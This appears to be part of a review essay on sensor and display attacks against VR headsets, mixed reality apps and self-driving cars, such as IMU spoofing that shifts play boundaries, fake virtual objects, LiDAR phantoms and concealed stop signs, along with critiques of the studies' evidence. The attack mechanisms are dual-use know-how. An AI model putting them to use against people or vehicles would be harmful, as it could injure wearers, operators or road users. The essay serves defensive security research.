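The correction normally works well. *XR Reality Check* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial devices with a motion-capture system accurate to less than half a millimetre. The Quest 3, the only one of the five that Jiang and colleagues also tested, had an average error of 4.5 centimetres over a whole path and less than 1 centimetre over each 10-centimetre stretch. Faster movement and bare walls made tracking worse, and on one pair of glasses the error doubled in a room without visual features. The 0.597-metre overshoot is about 13 times the Quest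 3's average path error, so normal inaccuracy is unlikely to explain it.

However, the cameras cannot correct everything. Saha and Absur (2026), in *Understanding Sensor Vulnerabilities in Industrial XR Tracking*, fed simulated faults into the open-source tracker OpenVINS, using a one-minute recording from a space 3 metres square. Their study is the closest follow-up from 2026, although it concerns accidental faults and nobody wore a headset.

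| Simulated fault | Mean position error |
|---|---|
| Half of all camera frames missing | 13 cm |
| No camera images for 10 seconds | 1 m |
| No IMU readings for 0.25 seconds | 18 cm |
| No IMU readings for 0.5 seconds | 151 m |
| No IMU readings for 1 second | 59 m |
| Slow gyroscope drift, lowest of three levels | 932 m |

The tracker uses the IMU to predict where the headset will be when the next image arrives, and a corrupted prediction makes it harder to match points between images. Working cameras therefore gave little protection against IMU faults. When Saha and Absur combined an IMU fault with missing camera frames, the error was less than 2% larger than with the IMU fault alone.

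These figures come from one tracker and one dataset recording, which was captured on a small drone rather than on a person's head. Some of the faults were also crude. For example, the researchers simulated a noisier IMU by multiplying its readings by a fixed factor. An error of a kilometre would also be too obvious to mislead a wearer for long.

Jiang and colleagues got much smaller errors when they added false IMU data to recordings for three other open-source trackers. The mean error for one of them, ORB-SLAM, rose from 0.149 to 0.404 metres in the worst case but stayed below 0.18 metres under most of the disturbances they tried. A stronger disturbance did not always cause a larger error, so a tracker that works under strong interference may not work under weak interference.

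How a tracker responds to losing its position also matters. In *Siren Song*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated false IMU readings in ORB-SLAM3 and OpenVINS. Small errors shifted the estimated path in both systems. With larger errors, ORB-SLAM3 restarted and reset its position to zero, while the OpenVINS estimate drifted without limit. In some runs, the OpenVINS error appeared only after the false readings had stopped, so a safeguard that checks only for an ongoing disturbance could miss its effects.

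### The boundary moves with the mistake

Before playing, a Quest wearer draws a perimeter around a clear area of floor. When the wearer's head or a controller gets close to the edge, a translucent grid appears and the headset fades in the view from its cameras, according to Meta's developer documentation. The headset triggers this warning by comparing the stored perimeter with its estimate of the wearer's position. It uses the same estimate to draw the virtual room, so one tracking error affects both the picture and the warning.

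Suppose the warning should appear at a distance w inside the boundary, but the position estimate is e metres behind the wearer. The wearer will then be e metres farther forward when the warning appears. If the nearest wall is b metres outside the boundary, the warning comes before the wall only if

e < w + b

and the wearer also needs room to stop. With w at 0.4 metres and e at 0.6, the warning comes 0.2 metres outside the boundary. That is harmless in a large empty room, but not if there is a wall right behind the line.

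For the walking experiment, Jiang and colleagues marked a safe zone 2.25 metres long on a flat floor, with a 0.65-metre "dangerous" zone beyond it in place of real obstacles. Participants walked quickly towards a virtual target near the boundary while the researchers disturbed the headset's IMU. The virtual room slid forward, taking the target and the boundary with it. Over 15 runs, participants went an average of 0.597 metres past the real boundary.

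Nobody hit anything because there were no obstacles. But at a quick walk, the average test run would have reached a wall 30 centimetres beyond the boundary. The same person may have done more than one of the 15 runs, and the average doesn't show how much the distances varied.

Late warnings can lead to injuries even when the headset's position estimate is correct. UploadVR, a virtual reality news site, reports that the Quest's "stationary" boundary, now the automatic default, switches to the camera view only once the wearer is completely outside it. The earlier version showed a grid as the wearer approached the edge. Several owners told the site that they had bumped into walls or furniture, and some had injured themselves or other people. These anecdotes don't establish an accident rate, but they support the last step of the pathway, in which a missed warning leads to a collision.

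### Why people follow the picture

A person walking in a headset still gets some information about movement from their own body. The balance organs in the inner ear sense acceleration, and the muscles and joints sense where the limbs are. Jiang and colleagues rely on two known weaknesses in how people use this information.

People can judge their current motion fairly well but are poor at adding it up into a complete path, a weakness called the path integration deficit. If the virtual room passes a little too slowly, a walker compensates by going farther and doesn't realize how much farther. People also tend to believe their eyes when vision conflicts with the felt position of the body. Because of this visual dominance, someone may accept a virtual hand as their own even when it is several centimetres from the real one.

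Virtual reality designers have used these effects for years. In redirected walking, software gradually rotates the virtual scene so that the wearer turns without noticing and can explore a large virtual space in a small room. A similar technique guides the wearer's hand to a real object that stands in for several virtual ones. Tseng, Khamis and colleagues (2022), in *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality*, warned that malicious software could use the same methods to cause injury. They also describe an earlier "human joystick" attack, in which Casey and colleagues used a software vulnerability to alter the boundary displayed in a headset and steer the wearer to a chosen place. The attack in *False Reality* starts at the sensor instead of in software, so checks for malicious apps would not detect it.

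Jiang and colleagues ran a separate test of how much of a mismatch people notice, with 10 volunteers who were familiar with virtual reality. Software, rather than a disturbed sensor, gradually slowed the volunteers' movement through the virtual room from full speed. The researchers had asked them to report anything unusual and had given a wrong position as an example. By the time the virtual speed had fallen to 80% of the real speed, one person had noticed.

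Participants in the walking experiment walked about 2.85 metres on average to cover what looked like 2.25 metres. If the error built up evenly, the view was moving at 79% of their real speed, almost exactly the level in the noticing test. A typical participant could therefore have walked 0.6 metres too far without realizing it.

In the software test, the virtual room stopped whenever the volunteer stopped, but a false velocity from the IMU keeps the room moving even when the wearer stands still, which is much easier to notice. Participants in the walking experiment had little chance to notice this because they were hurrying towards a target. Someone playing an ordinary game is more likely to notice it, because players often stop and look around.

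An ordinary player would probably be less alert than the volunteers in the noticing test, who were watching for problems, and this favours the attack. But the test had only 10 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the share who would notice runs from under 1% to about 45%. Jiang and colleagues say that the walkers failed to notice the shift, but they don't report how many did notice. They also required participants to wear protective equipment such as ear-muffs, which would have blocked sounds from the room that help people stay oriented.

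Multiplying the 85% success rate by the 90% who did not notice would not give a valid estimate of the chance of an unnoticed error, because the first figure comes from stationary headsets under favourable conditions and the second from a software simulation. An experiment that measured position error, walking distance and whether people noticed the error in the same run would provide that estimate.

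### The robot arm

In the second experiment, Jiang and colleagues disturbed the IMU in a PICO 4 Pro's handheld controller. The headset uses the controller's position to animate the wearer's avatar, the virtual body that copies their movements. A neural network estimates the position of the rest of the arm from the positions of the head and hands. The researchers connected the avatar to a real robot arm. A computer converted the avatar's hand position into the robot's coordinates, calculated the joint angles needed to reach it and sent them to the motors.

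Volunteers moved the controller back and forth in a straight line. During the disturbance, the robot arm swerved to one side in all 15 trials, with an average displacement of 0.626 metres.

The headset's infrared camera should have corrected the controller's IMU. But the Kalman filter that combines their readings bases its correction on the difference between its prediction and the camera's measurement, so it does not correct errors that do not show up in that difference. Having two sensors is therefore not enough evidence that the system is protected, and developers also have to test which errors the comparison misses.

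The evidence that users won't notice the shift is much weaker here than it was for walking. Ten volunteers wearing a Quest 2 moved freely while software gradually shifted their virtual hands away from their real ones. Two had noticed by the time the shift approached 0.09 metres. The robot arm's average displacement was 0.626 metres, about seven times as large, on a different headset and during a different task. The experiments show that a large displacement is possible and that a small one may go unnoticed, but not that an operator would miss a large one.

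A person walking in a headset gets hurt only if they keep trusting the picture, but a robot arm can hit someone before its operator has time to react. An error of 9 centimetres could also ruin precise work. Jiang and colleagues mention welding and remote surgery, although the robot arm they used held no tool and worked on no patient. If the arm's own controller limits its speed and the area it can reach, those limits still apply when the headset sends a false position.

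An operator who does notice can correct the arm. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues add a feedback loop that their four-stage pathway leaves out. In simplified form, their equation is

effect on the user = direct effect / (1 − L)

where L is the strength of the loop from perception through action and back to the sensors. They treat the feedback as positive, which makes the error grow. With L at 0.5, the effect doubles. But an operator who sees the arm drifting left and moves right provides negative feedback, and with L at −0.5 the effect falls to two thirds. Which of these happens depends on what the operator can see. A direct view of the real arm would make correction much easier than a view of the avatar alone.

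### The shaking display

The third and shortest pathway runs through the service that uses a single magnetic sensor to adjust the display to the distance between the wearer's eyes. The researchers used a magnetic field to change the Quest 2's reading by up to 10 millimetres, its entire range of settings, and made the picture shake by varying the field.

The display failed in 98 of 100 trials, compared with 85% and 87.5% for the other two services. The lack of a second sensor may explain the higher failure rate, although differences between the disturbances could also explain it.

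A shaking view causes sickness because the eyes see movement while the balance organs sense that the head is still. Fifteen people wore a Quest 2 during the disturbance and rated their dizziness from 0 (no discomfort) to 3 (severe). The average was 1.67, between mild and moderate. The study has no ratings from the same people wearing an undisturbed headset, and some people feel unwell in any headset, so the magnetic field may not have caused all of the dizziness.

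The researchers also measured how fast the picture moved and reported more sideways movement under attack than in a roller-coaster game. In the text they attribute this result to the magnetic disturbance, but in the graph's caption they attribute it to a disturbed IMU, so it is weak evidence for this pathway.

Dizziness is a real harm, and a dizzy person might fall, but the wearer can usually end this disturbance by taking the headset off.

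### Conflicting results on the same headset

*Siren Song*, published in February 2025, six months before *False Reality*, makes the sensor link look less certain. Huang and colleagues tested sound on two headsets and found that Microsoft's HoloLens 2 responded, but the Quest 3 showed no clear change in its IMU readings. Jiang and colleagues reported 15 successes in 20 trials on the Quest 3. The teams used different sound sources, and Huang and colleagues examined the raw sensor data while Jiang and colleagues examined the position estimate. The results could both be correct, but together they are weak evidence that the Quest 3 is either safe or unsafe.

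The teams' results also differ on whether the headset has to be moving. Huang and colleagues put the HoloLens 2 on a remote-controlled toy car. The headset's reported position suddenly jumped back to its starting point in more than 90% of trials with the car moving, but never when the headset was stationary. They suspect that the headset can filter out false readings as noise when it is stationary, but not when they are mixed with real motion. Jiang and colleagues, however, shifted the reported position of a Quest 2 that sat on a mannequin head. The two headsets run different tracking software, and Hu and colleagues note that the major manufacturers do not disclose their algorithms, so outsiders can't trace the error through either headset's software.

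The disturbance worked only at short range, so someone would have to stand close to the wearer or hide a device in the room. It affected a headset from 2.2 metres away at most, and from only about 1 metre in a less favourable direction. In the robot arm experiment, the source was about half a metre from the controller. The effect can outlast the disturbance, though, because a position error already in the tracker's estimate may remain after the readings return to normal.

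Jiang and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to the manufacturers but had received no reply when they submitted the paper. Meta responded to a different study, which Heikkilä (2024) covered in *VR headsets can be hacked with an Inception-style attack*. That study concerned a vulnerability in the Quest's software, so Meta's response doesn't establish whether the headset's motion sensors are adequately protected.

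### A vibrating headset and simpler safeguards

The safeguard that Jiang and colleagues built warns the wearer through touch. They attached a small vibrating motor, costing about one dollar, to a PICO 4 Pro. It vibrates according to the velocity that the IMU reports along one axis, v:

vibration strength = (1 − e^(−|v|)) × maximum strength

A wearer's head normally moves little along this axis, so the motor is almost still. A false velocity reading makes it vibrate when the wearer isn't moving that way, which is a sign that something is wrong. At a reported 1 metre per second, the motor runs at 63% of its maximum.

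Five volunteers who had never worn a headset tried the device without vibration and then with it. The average detection score rose from 1.8 to 3.2 out of 4, while the score for immersion (how real the experience felt) fell only from 2.8 to 2.6.

The detection scores reflect how quickly volunteers reported a problem: 4 means within 10 seconds, 3 within a minute, 2 within five minutes and 1 never. An average of 3.2 is a clear improvement, but the 2.85-metre walk in the first experiment takes about two seconds at normal walking speed. Most of the reports could therefore have come after a collision, and even a perfect score would not show that the warning came in time.

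The order of the test also favored the safeguard, because all five volunteers used the vibrating version second, after they had some experience of the headset and the attack. The results don't include a false alarm rate, which could be high in a game with a lot of movement along the monitored axis. A small false velocity would produce only a weak vibration.

A check inside the software could react faster than a person. Jiang and colleagues suggest training a program to compare the IMU's rotation readings with the movement in the camera images, but they did not build it. Huang and colleagues suggest filters that keep the effects of sound out of the sensor's output, and fixed reference points in the room to stop virtual objects from moving abnormally.

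Reference points also help when tracking fails without an attack. *Moving Beyond the Flat Screen* (2026) describes outdoor studies in which a brief loss of tracking shifted the virtual world and disoriented participants. Microsoft's Azure Spatial Anchors, which pinned virtual objects to fixed places, reduced the problem. But the researchers had to realign the anchors by hand each time the application restarted, and Microsoft has since discontinued the service.

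The simplest safeguard is empty floor space, and Meta's safety instructions tell wearers to clear the play area and leave a buffer around it. The buffer increases b in the boundary formula and protects against tracking errors up to its own width. A one-metre buffer would have covered the average overshoot in the walking experiment, but perhaps not the longest.

Jiang and colleagues left out mixed reality devices because the pathway to harm they describe assumes that the wearer cannot see the real surroundings. Seeing the room might protect wearers, since they are less likely to walk into a wall they can see. But they may also get less protection from the headset's virtual boundary, which Meta lets developers turn off in mixed reality apps. Meta warns in its health guidance that the camera view is no substitute for the boundary, and virtual objects can hide real obstacles.

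## Mixed reality headsets: altered displays and the decisions people make

Mixed reality, which many researchers call augmented reality, combines real and virtual objects in one view. The wearer has to judge which objects are real, what they are and whether to act on them, and can get this wrong even when every sensor in the headset is working.

### How a virtual object gets into the room

The pathway has six stages:

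camera and depth data → spatial map → placement of virtual objects → display → the wearer's judgement → action

Suppose a navigation app puts an arrow on the floor of a corridor. The headset's cameras and depth sensors measure the corridor, and a mapping service turns the measurements into a spatial map, a 3D model of the floor, walls and furniture. The app attaches the arrow to a patch of floor on the map. A rendering service draws the arrow from the wearer's current viewpoint and uses the depth data to hide any part that a real object should cover. The wearer sees the arrow, decides whether to trust it, and walks. If the wearer reaches for a virtual object, the app uses hand tracking to work out which object to move, then updates the display.

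A false depth reading could put the arrow in the wrong place, much as false motion readings misplaced the boundary in virtual reality. In the main user studies of mixed reality, however, the false content enters later, usually through an app. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the sensors and operating system are sound and that only the content an app draws is false. Comparing one sensor with another would not detect this false content.

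False content can also replace the view of the room itself. Some headsets show the room through cameras, and *SwitchAR* (2025) describes a program that swaps this live view for a 3D reconstruction of the same place. None of the 20 participants noticed the swap, and only one noticed the manipulation that followed. They missed the swap again in a second run, after the researchers had told them that a manipulation had happened.

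### Redirected clicks and invisible barriers

In *Just stop doing everything for now!*, Sajid, Bukhari and colleagues (2025) interfered with the code that connects a wearer's hand movements to virtual objects on Microsoft's HoloLens 2. They assumed that the harmful code came from a third-party add-on to a shared app. In one manipulation, click redirection, the participant drags one virtual object and a different one moves. In the other, spatial occlusion, an invisible barrier stops the participant from selecting objects at a distance, although they can still reach in and select them by hand.

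The 20 participants, all students at one university, worked in pairs from separate rooms. They made virtual copies of paper shapes and assembled the copies into a picture of a rocket. Each pair did this once without interference and once under each manipulation, in varying order. Beforehand, the researchers showed participants definitions of common cyberattacks and told them to watch for anything unusual.

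| Condition | Mean time to finish | Participants who reported an attack | Mean rating of own performance (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 5.25 minutes | 30% | 3.35 |
| Click redirection | 8.54 minutes | About 70% | 2.85 |
| Invisible barrier | 6.54 minutes | Under 50% | 3.50 |

Only the extra time under click redirection was statistically significant. The 30% in the first row are false alarms, which happened because the headset sometimes misread a pinching gesture. Compared with that 30%, click redirection raised reports of an attack by about 40 percentage points and the barrier by less than 20, or fewer than four people. Many people who reported an attack named the wrong kind.

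Sajid and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since click redirection resembles a trick that malicious websites use and the barrier has no common equivalent on a flat screen. But visibility could also explain it. Users can see an object move, whereas a selection blocked by a barrier looks just like a failed pinch. The study tested only one manipulation of each kind, so it can't separate the two explanations.

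Participants often got around the barrier without realizing it was there. Most of those who never mentioned a workaround had walked up and grabbed the object. Others blamed themselves, the headset or their partner. One participant found that part of the rocket had moved, assumed their partner had done it, and said, "Just stop doing everything for now!"

The study has much less evidence on delay. The researchers tried a network delay only in a pilot with eight people, then dropped it because it risked frustrating participants, who could do nothing about it. They also dropped a smaller barrier that surrounded a single object, because most people couldn't tell it from the larger one.

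### Mistaking virtual things for real ones

*Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines a compromised app that has a legitimate purpose, such as helping the wearer tidy a desk. The app gets truthful information about the room but uses the headset's ordinary drawing functions to add false objects or disguise real ones.

The researchers told 26 participants that they were evaluating apps for the Apple Vision Pro. Each participant did all four tasks in about 25 minutes.

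| Task | False content | What participants did | What they believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building with blocks | Virtual copies of real blocks, which opened an advert when touched | All 26 touched a copy | 22 took at least one copy for a real block |
| Tidying a desk | Virtual flowers on a bin, pens in a cup and fruit in a tray | 22, 17 and 7 gave up on the step that needed the object | 11 could tell that the flowers were virtual |
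| Choosing products | Virtual logos, patterns and slogans on identical goods | 22 or 23 let them influence each choice | Many knew that the designs were virtual |
| Walking between tasks | A virtual warning sign, table and stack of boxes | 23 walked around at least one | 3 took them for real |

Wang and colleagues report success rates of 85% to 100%, but these count changes in behaviour, and the last column shows that people often changed their behaviour without being wrong about what was real. Of the 23 who took a detour, 20 knew that the obstacles were virtual. Some thought that an obstacle might be hiding something real, and walking around it took very little effort. A map that only links false display to false belief to action would leave out most of these detours, so it also needs an arrow directly from the display to the action.

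People made a different error with the bin. Eleven recognized that the flowers were virtual, so they assumed the whole flowerpot was virtual too and never looked for a real bin underneath.

Every round included false content. The researchers argue that the result without it is obvious, because nobody walks around an obstacle on a clear path. That is reasonable for the walking task but less so for the others. They assumed that people would split about evenly between identical products, but the prices differed, so most people might normally pick the cheaper one. In the block task, participants who touched more copies took longer to finish, but each touch started a 10-second advert, and slower builders had more time to touch a copy.

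The lack of a comparison also weakens the researchers' claim that the most dangerous attacks feel the best. Participants found the shopping and walking apps easier to use than the other two, but shopping and walking may be easier than building and tidying. The manipulations in the shopping and walking tasks weren't clearly more effective, since the share of people affected was similar in all four tasks and highest for the blocks.

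At first, no participant attributed the strange events to an attack. They suspected a software bug or thought the events were part of the experiment. The cover story may have encouraged this, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because Sajid and colleagues had warned their participants about attacks and many of them also blamed glitches.

### Added delay in a rescue exercise

*CAESAR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed reality search-and-rescue exercise built to test how teams cope with interference. The interference comes from an app or from the software that connects the headsets, and it can disturb the display, falsify content, record head and eye movements, or overload the network and processor. One version adds errors to the head position after the tracking service has calculated it. To the wearer, this might look the same as interference with the motion sensor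 (IMU), but a check that compares the IMU with the cameras would miss it.

The user study tested only delay, which the researchers produced by making the display respond late and lowering its frame rate. Eleven pairs searched a virtual building for hostages while avoiding fire and gas. They had to defeat a set number of computer-controlled enemies before rescuing a hostage. Each of the five floors had a different delay.

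| Floor | Added delay | Rescues by all pairs | Mean time per rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 11 | 56 seconds |
| 2 | 17 milliseconds | 15 | 62 seconds |
| 3 | 62 milliseconds | 30 | 37 seconds |
| 4 | 9 milliseconds | 21 | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 25 milliseconds | 28 | 35 seconds |

The pairs rescued the most hostages on the two floors with the longest delays. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the delay by starting rescues sooner. But every pair went through the floors in the same order, and the last three floors were the fastest. Practice alone would produce the same result. Trust in the system followed a similar pattern. It was slightly higher on floors 3 to 5 than on floor 1, but did not differ significantly between floors 1 and 2. The researchers acknowledge that order may have mattered but doubt that practice explains everything.

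Because delay and practice changed together, the study can't show whether delay helped or hurt. It does show that teams could still do the task with up to 62 milliseconds of added delay, and that their trust did not fall sharply. Hostages had less health left after longer rescues, but this would probably happen without any delay because the exercise drains their health over time.

### Measured effects and imagined harms

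Participants in these studies lost time, gave up on tasks, chose different products and took detours. None of the studies reports an injury caused by the false content. In the walking task, the researchers had cleared the floor of real hazards and someone accompanied each participant.

The more serious harms are hypothetical. Before their experiment, Wang and colleagues asked 12 researchers to invent attacks, and the resulting 36 scenarios included fake emergency exits, signs that lead pedestrians towards danger, and confusion in a surgical team. Sajid and colleagues raise the possibility of harm in remote medical work. Such harms are plausible, since an attack that diverts people could send them along a dangerous route, but nobody has measured how often people would follow a false sign towards a visible hazard.

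Wang and colleagues also partly assumed the start of the pathway. They did not take over an existing app, and they positioned ready-made copies of the blocks by hand. Their experiment tests the links from display to action, but it does not measure how likely an attacker is to succeed in altering the display.

Headset users can miss real hazards even without an attack. Kim, Giesbrecht and Höllerer (2025) found that walkers were less aware of uncommon objects around them when the headset showed more virtual content. A malicious app might therefore cause harm just by showing too much virtual content.

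### A framework for the human link

The mapping methods described earlier explain little about how a display affects the wearer's decisions. To fill this gap, Teymourian, Webb and colleagues (2025) reviewed 80 articles on security, information theory and psychology in *SoK: Come Together*. They divide deception in mixed reality into two groups. Channel attacks make true information harder to get by hiding it, blocking it or obscuring it with noise. Processing attacks supply false information that the wearer accepts as true.

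For channel attacks, they use Claude Shannon's formula for the most information a channel can carry:

C = W × log₂(1 + S / (N_A + N_E))

C is the capacity in bits per second, W is the bandwidth, S is the signal strength, N_A is noise from the attacker and N_E is ordinary noise. If S is 15 and N_E is 1, the channel can carry 4 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. An attacker who adds noise of 4 cuts that to 2. Shutting off the display reduces both W and C to zero.

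A fake exit sign doesn't reduce the capacity at all, because the headset transmits it perfectly. For processing attacks, the framework therefore measures mimicry, or how closely a false message X resembles a genuine one Y:

M = 1 − (K(XY) − min(K(X), K(Y))) / max(K(X), K(Y))

Teymourian and colleagues call K an editing function. In the mathematics they borrow, K is the length of the shortest complete description of a message, and K(XY) is that length for both messages together. M is close to 1 when the messages are identical, because describing both takes hardly more than describing one, and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

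The framework then describes how the wearer processes the message, dividing perception into three stages: selecting what to notice, organizing it into objects and interpreting what it means. The analyst rates an attack from low to high on how much it disrupts each stage and each of four kinds of attention, and notes whether it involves working or long-term memory. This breakdown is the framework's main contribution, because it divides deception into steps that an experiment can test separately. For example, too much virtual content mostly affects selection, while a bin disguised as a flowerpot affects interpretation.

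The ratings are expert judgements, and Teymourian and colleagues say the framework needs experimental validation. They suggest comparing threats by adding up the ratings. But an attack that scores high on interpretation and low on everything else would get a low total, even though one wrong interpretation may be enough to cause an accident.

The user studies suggest two corrections to the framework. It treats blocked access as something that users often notice, but fewer than half of the participants reported an attack when they met the invisible barrier. And although its diagram includes decision-making, its ratings cover only perception, attention and memory. The 20 people who walked around obstacles they knew were virtual had interpreted the scene correctly, so the important step for them was the decision. Mimicry doesn't explain their behaviour, because the imitation hadn't fooled them.

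### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Marking virtual content is the most direct way to reduce confusion about what is real. Wang and colleagues propose that the operating system record where every object comes from, warn wearers before they do something consequential, and offer a mode that temporarily removes everything apps have drawn. In interviews, 18 of their 26 participants supported marks that depend on the situation, but nobody in the study tried them. Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic (2025), in *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion*, propose a way to test whether visual cues stop people from remembering virtual things as real, but they don't yet have results.

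In this experiment, a label saying "virtual" would have told most of the walkers and many of the shoppers something they already knew, and it might not have helped the people who dismissed the entire flowerpot. The mode that removes virtual objects seems more promising for both the bin and the obstacles, because it would show people what is really there.

Limits on what apps may draw could work without the wearer noticing anything. Arya, an earlier research platform, enforces rules about where virtual objects may appear, but Wang and colleagues point out that it ignores what those objects mean. A virtual table standing on the floor could satisfy such rules and still redirect someone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the operating system also ask for confirmation before consequential actions. Sajid and colleagues recommend a control that reveals every object, including transparent ones, which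 would expose the invisible barrier. They also recommend highlighting whichever object the wearer is moving, which would expose a redirected click. Neither team tested its proposals.

The evidence for automatic checking is better, at least in recorded scenes. *ViDDAR* (2025) describes a system that detected virtual objects blocking important real ones with 92% accuracy in about half a second. For virtual content that changed the meaning of real information, accuracy fell to 82% and the check took 9.6 seconds. Xiu and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, on 312 headset videos. Half of the videos contained virtual items that contradicted each other, such as an arrow pointing left beside the words "turn right". The best model, GPT-5, was right 88% of the time but took about 19 seconds, in which a person could walk about 25 metres. All 11 models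 date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

Accuracy on a balanced set of videos is also a poor guide to how often a checker would raise false alarms in daily use. If a checker is right 88% of the time, both on scenes that contain a contradiction and on scenes that don't, and one scene in 100 contains one, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. A contradiction checker would also have no basis for flagging a single false sign that nothing else in the display contradicts.

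The evidence for user training is mixed at best. A short briefing on conventional cyberattacks did not prevent Sajid and colleagues' participants from missing the barrier, and participants in *SwitchAR* did no better after learning that a manipulation had happened. Neither group practised recognizing the manipulation it faced, so longer training might still work. In 2023, Cheng, Tian and colleagues found in *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* that the defensive strategies people invented sometimes backfired. Touch was the most reliable test in *Is It Real?*, but in the block task it also set off the advert.

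## Self-driving cars: phantom vehicles and altered traffic signs

A person wearing a mixed reality headset decides whether to believe the display, but in a self-driving car, software decides whether to accept the sensor input, and it relies heavily on earlier detections. The tracker keeps a vehicle on record through a few missed frames, and some production cars store a detected traffic sign until they drive past it. This makes a phantom vehicle easier to sustain, because it stays on record when the detector briefly stops reporting it. It also makes a real sign harder to hide, because one clear detection may be enough for the car to store it.

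### Two routes from a false return to hard braking

Zhang and colleagues illustrate SEPG, their graph of errors and the conditions that link them, with a LiDAR attack that makes a car brake for a vehicle that isn't there. A LiDAR normally can't tell an echo of its own pulse from any other light that arrives at the right moment, according to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026). A hostile laser can therefore add points to the scan, and if the points look enough like a car, the detector reports one. The published graph then has two routes to the same physical effect:

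- Direct route: false returns → LiDAR detection → fused detection → hard braking
- Prediction route: false returns → LiDAR detection → fused detection → track → predicted conflict → hard braking

On either route, the phantom must first get through sensor fusion, which here combines the LiDAR with a camera. On the direct route, the phantom must also be close to the car, since a planner doesn't need to brake hard for something far ahead.

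Phantom vehicles are hardest to create at close range. An attacker can add only a limited number of points within a narrow range of angles, and a real car returns far more points when it is near. The number of laser pulses that hit a car falls roughly with the square of its distance, so a car 5 metres away returns about 36 times as many points as the same car at 30 metres. A sparse cluster of points might therefore pass for a distant car but not for one just ahead. Zhang and colleagues consider phantoms within 5 metres difficult to create against modern sensors and robust detectors, and they conclude that the direct approach is often impractical.

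On the prediction route, a phantom can cause braking from a medium distance. The tracker links its detections into one moving object and fills in the gaps, which raises the error's continuity from medium to high. The predictor then projects the object's movement forward. If the track has a sideways speed of 1 metre per second, the predictor moves the object 3 metres sideways over three seconds, most of the width of a lane. This puts the object's predicted position directly in the car's path, so the planner brakes, although no sensor has detected anything nearby. A tracking error about a real car could have the same effect.

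Zhang and colleagues call this route more feasible and write that existing techniques can meet its conditions. But their own review gives some reasons for caution, since the phantom has to appear to move, the error has to last, and the predicted conflict has to be close enough to matter. The conflict was not close enough in the simulated cut-in described earlier.

In the closest physical demonstration that Zhang and colleagues cite, researchers caused LiDAR detection errors by placing objects around a parked car, without using a laser. The predictor then made a wrong forecast, and the approaching vehicle braked hard to give way to the parked car. This is good evidence that a small detection error can lead to an emergency, but Zhang and colleagues still describe the effect of such combined errors on complete vehicles as underexplored.

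### Braking for nothing

SEPG treats braking itself as a physical impact, but the danger depends on the traffic behind. In the *MirrorGuard* simulations, where a reflection created the phantom, a following car reacted to the unexpected stop after 1.75 seconds. It hit the braking vehicle in every run with the attack and in no other run. When the researchers kept the reflecting board in place but turned off its reflection, the vehicle did not stop, which rules out the board itself as the cause. Whether a real following car would crash depends on its speed and following distance.

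Reflections also caused trouble outside simulation. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used controlled real-world experiments to check a model of how mirrors mislead a LiDAR. The paper reports that phantom objects entered Autoware's occupancy grid, the driving software's equivalent of the warehouse robot's cost map, and led to hazardous driving.

An error about a real object can avoid the close-range problem altogether. A stereo camera finds the same point in two images taken side by side and calculates its distance from the shift between them:

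distance = focal length × camera spacing / shift

If the software matches the wrong points, it calculates the wrong shift and therefore the wrong distance. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) made one commercial stereo camera place real obstacles up to 12 metres too close or 20 metres too far away. In a real-world driving test, half a second of this triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. They also reproduced the effect in simulation at speeds up to 40 kilometres per hour. An attack can therefore trigger braking directly by falsifying only the distance to a real object. The close-range limit in the SEPG example applies to LiDAR phantoms and can't be assumed to hold for false distances in general.

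### The 2023 stop-sign result and its limits

Since at least 2017, researchers had been printing patterns that hid traffic signs from detectors, but they usually tested only the detector. In 2023, Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether such attacks change how a car drives. None of the published attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign, because the tracker had already recorded the sign.

That zero depended on how hard the car could brake. For a speed v and a constant deceleration a,

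braking distance = v² / 2a

At 35 miles per hour, a car needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and about 36 metres if it brakes at 3.4. With gentler braking, it must therefore recognize the sign earlier, when the sign looks smaller and the detector misses it more often. The main experiments used the shorter stopping distances. When Wang, Luo and colleagues tried gentler braking at 35 miles per hour, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with tracker settings from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and in 50% with settings from Autoware. The same attack caused no violations with hard braking.

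Results also differed for pedestrians. An existing attack, a printed shirt that hides its wearer from the detector, led to a simulated collision in an average of 47% of runs without any redesign. Two of the three detectors had no collisions at 25 miles per hour, but at 35 their collision rates were 60% and 80%. With the oldest detector, every run at 30 or 35 miles per hour ended in a collision. Each setting had only 10 runs, and the simulator dropped detections at random to match rates measured on video, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

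The study is often cited as proof that an attack that fools one component may have no effect on the car. It supports that claim for stop signs and hard braking, but not the broader idea that tracking makes cars safe from hidden objects. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) uses the result as a central reason to test attacks on real hardware with the whole control loop running.

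### Sign memory in production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on the traffic sign recognition systems of production cars. Their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers call the cars C1 to C4 and don't reveal which is which.

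The researchers reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign and prepared each one against two research detectors, which gave six altered versions of each sign. They did not use the cars' own software in this preparation. On a closed rooftop car park, they drove past every altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour and checked whether the car displayed the sign when it should.

| Car | Signs it recognizes | Altered signs that stayed hidden | Remembered a sign for 60 seconds |
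|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
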